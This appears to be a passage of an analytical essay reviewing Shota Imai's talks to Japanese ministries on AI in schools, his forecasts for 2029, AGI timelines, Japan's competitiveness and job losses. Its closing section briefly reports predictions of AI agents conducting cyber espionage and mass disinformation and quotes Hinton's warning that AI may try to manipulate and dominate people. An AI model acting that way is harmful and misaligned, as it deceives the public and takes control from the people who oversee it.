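His main reason was that generative AI works better for more capable users. An image-recognition or game-playing program performs the same for a primary school pupil as for an AI researcher, he said, but the output of generative AI depends heavily on the user. He also expects AI to beat people at any problem somebody has already set, which leaves people to find the problems worth solving and to judge the AI's answers. That takes expert knowledge, which nobody can acquire without a basic education.

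He suggested that pupils use AI at the start and end of a stage of a subject, so they could see for themselves that they solved problems better with it once they knew the subject.

His advice fits poorly with his prediction in the same talk that AI will make most differences in ability matter less. If a weak pupil with a good AI can do nearly as well as a strong one, pupils have less reason to learn basic knowledge. He makes an exception for top specialists, but it won't apply to most pupils.

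Hokuto Konno, a mathematician at the University of Tokyo, came to a similar view two years later, when models were much stronger. In *AIについての追記* (2026), a note for prospective graduate students, Konno argues that people can't ask AI useful questions about mathematics they have never worked through. Machines have long been able to solve quadratic equations, but a student who has never solved one by hand would struggle to understand what solving an equation means.

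Some experimental evidence supports this too. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower when both groups later took an exam without it. A chatbot designed to give hints largely avoided this harm.

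Mutsumi Imai (2024) focused on this sort of harm in her own talk to the panel on 3 September. She worried that careless use of AI would encourage children to look for easy answers without "symbol grounding", which means connecting words and symbols to things they understand from experience. For example, a child can memorise a rule for fractions without seeing that a half is more than a third. From testing children, she had the impression that about 70% had not mastered the curriculum, and she asked what schools would cut to make room for AI.

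Both Imais therefore opposed letting AI skills crowd out the basics. Shota Imai was more hopeful about AI as a study aid, and thought it could give pupils confidence and make up for teachers' limited time. Mutsumi Imai doubted that any tutor, human or AI, could pass living knowledge directly to a child, and thought schools should focus on the ability to learn.

The ministry's summary of the views it had heard, *これまでの会議における主な御発表・御意見について* (September 2024), does not name the speakers, but several passages closely match Shota Imai's slides. These passages cover what AI could then do, the possibility that language models will always produce some false statements, and his view that a minimum of AI literacy is enough for compulsory education. The summary omits his five-year predictions but includes Mutsumi Imai's concerns about overloaded schools and easy answers.

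His influence is harder to find in the guidelines the ministry published that December. According to the ministry's presentation *学校現場における生成AIの利活用* (2025), they treat AI as a tool that can extend human abilities, leave the final judgement to people, and warn that false output is hard to prevent completely. Imai would agree with all of this, but so would many others who spoke to the panel. The guidelines tend to go against his most distinctive point, because they ask teachers to develop pupils' ability to use AI deliberately within each subject.

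### Three predictions for 2029

Imai also gave the panel three predictions for the next five years. He said it would be somewhat dishonest for a researcher to forecast further ahead, since almost nobody in 2020 could have predicted the generative AI boom only three years later.

Ten months later, on 25 June 2025, Imai told the Finance Ministry's research institute that two of the three had nearly come true within about a month. His wording had changed by then.

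| Subject | August 2024 | June 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar ability | AI exceeds humans in almost all abilities, with doctorate-level knowledge in every field | AI is on a par with doctorate holders | Largely true of knowledge, but not yet of almost all abilities |
| Physical work | AI can do a considerable part of it | "A little difficult", with considerable progress in 2024 | Open |
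| Automated research | A considerable part becomes possible in fields such as computer science and mathematics | Most becomes possible in such fields | True of mathematics in the original wording |

The change to the white-collar prediction made it much easier to meet. Imai counted it as nearly fulfilled on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. The best evidence for his view is o1's score on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. He had told the education panel that people with doctorates got 65% right in their own field, while the best models scored in the high 50s. The first version of o1 scored about 73% on a selected subset of the questions, against about 70% for experts OpenAI recruited. But OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a doctorate holder in every respect, and most white-collar work doesn't consist of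 answering exam questions.

By late 2026 models are far better at real work, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is still doubtful that they exceed people in almost all white-collar abilities, partly for reasons Imai himself has given. In March 2026 he said that senior staff were still gaining jobs because much of their work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words. His prediction runs until August 2029, so it may still come true.

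In June 2025, Imai cited The AI Scientist as his evidence on automated research. The system, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. It was released six days after the talk in which he made his prediction, so it must have been finished or nearly finished by then. Its release therefore showed that he hadn't known about it, not that the field had made five years of progress in a week. He also said that a top AI conference had accepted a paper written by AI, but the paper was accepted by a workshop at the conference, where the standard for acceptance is lower.

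The prediction has held up well since then. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Konno expects people to remember 2026 as the year when AI's effect on the subject crossed a threshold. Konno writes that putting existing questions to AI can now produce new results, because people haven't yet tried many of those questions with it. The prediction's claim about "most" research is harder to judge. Konno considers human understanding part of mathematics, and thinks correct results that nobody understands have little value in themselves, even as their number grows.

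Imai has become more specific about physical work. In *農山漁村 x AIに関わる 2026年のAI研究重要トピック* ("Key topics in 2026 AI research for farming, mountain and fishing villages"), his slides for an agriculture ministry symposium on 13 March 2026, he called talk of a "ChatGPT moment" for robots clearly exaggerated. He warned the audience not to be fooled by acrobatic demonstrations, because the real test is the dexterity people use in everyday tasks without thinking. The event flyer, *新結合で拓く地域の活性化と農山漁村の未来* (2026), lists him as a speaker.

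He still expected researchers to solve most of the technical problems in one to three years, or by March 2029 at the latest, five months before his original deadline. Robots might therefore be able to do much physical work by that deadline, even if few households or small firms own one.

### Reading ten years as three

Imai also told the Finance Ministry audience that AI researchers are almost always right about what will happen but expect it too late. He advises interpreting a researcher's forecast of ten years as three. He asked the audience to assume that everything in his own talk would happen sooner and on a larger scale than he said. The main exception he allows is getting real robots to perform human-like physical tasks.

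He gave four cases but cited no sources for them:

- **Tomaso Poggio**, an MIT professor, said in 2014 that AI able to understand the content of images was at least 20 years away. Imai says it partly arrived in 2015. Google researchers published a system that wrote captions for photographs in November 2014, so he is, if anything, being cautious.
- **Max Tegmark**, also at MIT, recommended careers that machines seemed unlikely to take over soon, including law, engineering and art. Imai says generative AI has since affected more than half of them especially strongly. He dates the advice to 2020, but it appeared in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in 2017. Being affected by AI is also a much weaker outcome than automation.
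- **"Professor M"**, Imai's own teacher and almost certainly Yutaka Matsuo, expected AI to understand language by about 2025. Imai says ChatGPT nearly achieved this in 2022.
- **Ray Kurzweil**, a futurist, predicted that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. Imai says AI had effectively passed by 2024. That is reasonable for short conversations, but Kurzweil has a public bet on the question that requires interviews lasting two hours.

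All four forecasts seem to have been too cautious, but they don't support a factor of three in ten. Poggio forecast 20 years and it took roughly one, or 5% of the forecast. Kurzweil made his 30-year prediction in 1999, so even if 2024 counts as success, it took 25 years, or 83%.

A bigger problem is that Imai chose cases that fit. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, possibly ten. Imai's rule would have shortened that to between 18 months and three years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and Hinton has admitted he got the timing wrong. The counterexample is awkward for Imai because he introduces Hinton in the next part of his talk as standing at the summit of AI research.

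Surveys support the rule better, because their respondents aren't chosen for having been wrong. In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was 2060. When they repeated the survey with a larger group a year later, the answer was 2047. Researchers evidently came to think their earlier dates were too late, but this doesn't show that the new ones are also too late.

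Imai's prediction about research also fits the rule reasonably well. The rule would shorten his five years to 18 months, ending in February 2026, and Konno places the change in mathematics in 2026. The rule is therefore a useful warning against assuming that software will improve slowly, but it is much too crude to predict dates.

### When AGI might arrive

In June 2025, Imai mostly cited other people's forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He quoted Hinton as saying five to 20 years, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a few years to perhaps ten, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as early as 2026. Yann LeCun predicted several years to ten, but warned that language models alone might not be enough. Yoshua Bengio's forecast, which was miscaptioned as LeCun's, was "just a few years to ten". Sam Altman of OpenAI gave 2030 or 2031 for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, rather than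 for AGI.

Imai said in March 2026 that AGI might appear around 2030 if performance kept rising with scale. His rule would shorten those four years to a little over one, moving the date to mid-2027. It's unclear which date he believes, because he may already have corrected the 2030 forecast for his tendency to predict dates that are too late.

Imai sometimes trusts the forecasters he quotes too much. He tells the Finance Ministry audience that Amodei's predictions are more sincere than those of executives who have only fame and money, because Amodei has done research in physics and biology. That background is a good reason to take Amodei seriously, but he also runs a company that raises money on the promise of powerful AI.

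Imai also misreports Amodei's prediction. He says Amodei predicted that human lifespans will probably reach about 150 within five to ten years, but Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* counts those years from when powerful AI first exists.

His forecast for AI agents has a firmer basis, because he cites the research organisation METR, which measures how long tasks take skilled people and then checks whether AI can complete them. METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, and Imai told officials that agents might automate month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031.

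The best models managed tasks of about one hour in early 2025. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes between seven and eight doublings, or a little over four years, which gives a date in mid-2029. The same trend implies three doublings by December 2026, from one hour to eight, and agents can now do at least a day's work. But METR counts a task length as reached when a model succeeds half the time, which Imai doesn't mention. An office that needs work to be right nearly every time would have to wait longer.

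### Japan's position

In the same talk, Imai said that from 2022 to 2024 Japan had not even reached the starting line in generative AI. It had around a hundredth of its competitors' specialised chips, and he compared its position to fighting aircraft with bamboo spears. He argued that DeepSeek's openness, together with slowing gains from larger training runs, had removed this obstacle, and that Japan could now use its engineering skill and culture to compete at the forefront.

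DeepSeek made it easier for Japanese companies to start, but companies everywhere could use its model too, so it gave Japan no advantage.

Computing power also remained a problem. According to the industry ministry's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の現状と今後* (May 2025), the government was still subsidising computing power for Japanese model developers, and more than 300 people had gained development experience in the first round of the programme. Imai expected models for robotics and scientific discovery to keep growing, which favours the developers with the most money to spend.

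The evidence since then is against him. In its introduction to *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* in October 2026, 東洋経済オンライン (Toyo Keizai Online) described AI development as a contest between the United States and China and asked whether Japan had any way to win. Sakana AI was worth about ¥400 billion by then, which is a lot for a young company, but Imai had put the leading American firms' investments at up to trillions of yen.

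Imai also lists testifying as an expert witness before the Diet, Japan's parliament, in April 2025 on the Rapidus bill. The bill would support makers of next-generation chips, and the company Rapidus would be a main beneficiary, according to *Japan approves Rapidus investment plan with tax incentives, new semiconductor bonds* (Chiang and Li, 2025).

His 2026 advice to the agriculture ministry was more modest and probably more useful. Imai recommended redesigning farm work and paperwork so that machines can handle them, and changing rules that cause delays regardless of the technology. He argued that these steps would help however AI develops, and that cheap models small enough for farm machinery would eventually arrive. He also urged farmers to say what they would buy, because developers won't train models on Japan's agricultural data unless they expect to make money.

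Imai cited research suggesting that the model size needed for a given performance halves every three months. As an example, he compared GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023, with Google's Gemma 3, which had 4 billion and ranked slightly higher in a public vote. That 450-fold reduction is almost nine halvings, which would take a little over two years at the cited rate. Gemma 3 came out two years after GPT-4, so the example fits the rate well. However, OpenAI never confirmed GPT-4's size, and a vote measures which answers people like, so the smaller model may still contain much less knowledge.

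### Jobs, deception and loss of control

Imai discusses the risk to jobs more than any other. In June 2025 he expected AI agents to automate most work that people do entirely on computers, and said that society would have more leisure but also have to face unemployment. By March 2026, he was telling the agriculture ministry that AI really was taking jobs. He relied on *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment had fallen among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. Imai thinks this is because employers can write down a junior's tasks more easily than a senior's. The study is good evidence that a gap has opened between the two groups, but weaker evidence that AI is the only cause.

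He was less careful with an earlier study, which he said found that AI would affect 80% of occupations and could replace more than half the work in a fifth of those. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had estimated that about 80% of American workers, not occupations, could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. They counted a task as affected if AI could greatly speed it up, which may or may not lead to job losses.

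Imai also told the Finance Ministry audience that agents would become capable of long, accurate cyber espionage and of disinformation on a scale too large for people to monitor. He listed both as future abilities alongside office administration and Nobel-level research, and did not propose any defences. For schools, he had the more ordinary concern that pupils might learn false information made up by a model.

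In these talks, Imai raises the possibility of AI itself seizing control only by quoting Hinton's warning that AI may eventually try to manipulate and dominate people. He tells his audience that people call Hinton the god of AI research, but he doesn't say whether he shares Hinton's fear or what the government should do about it.
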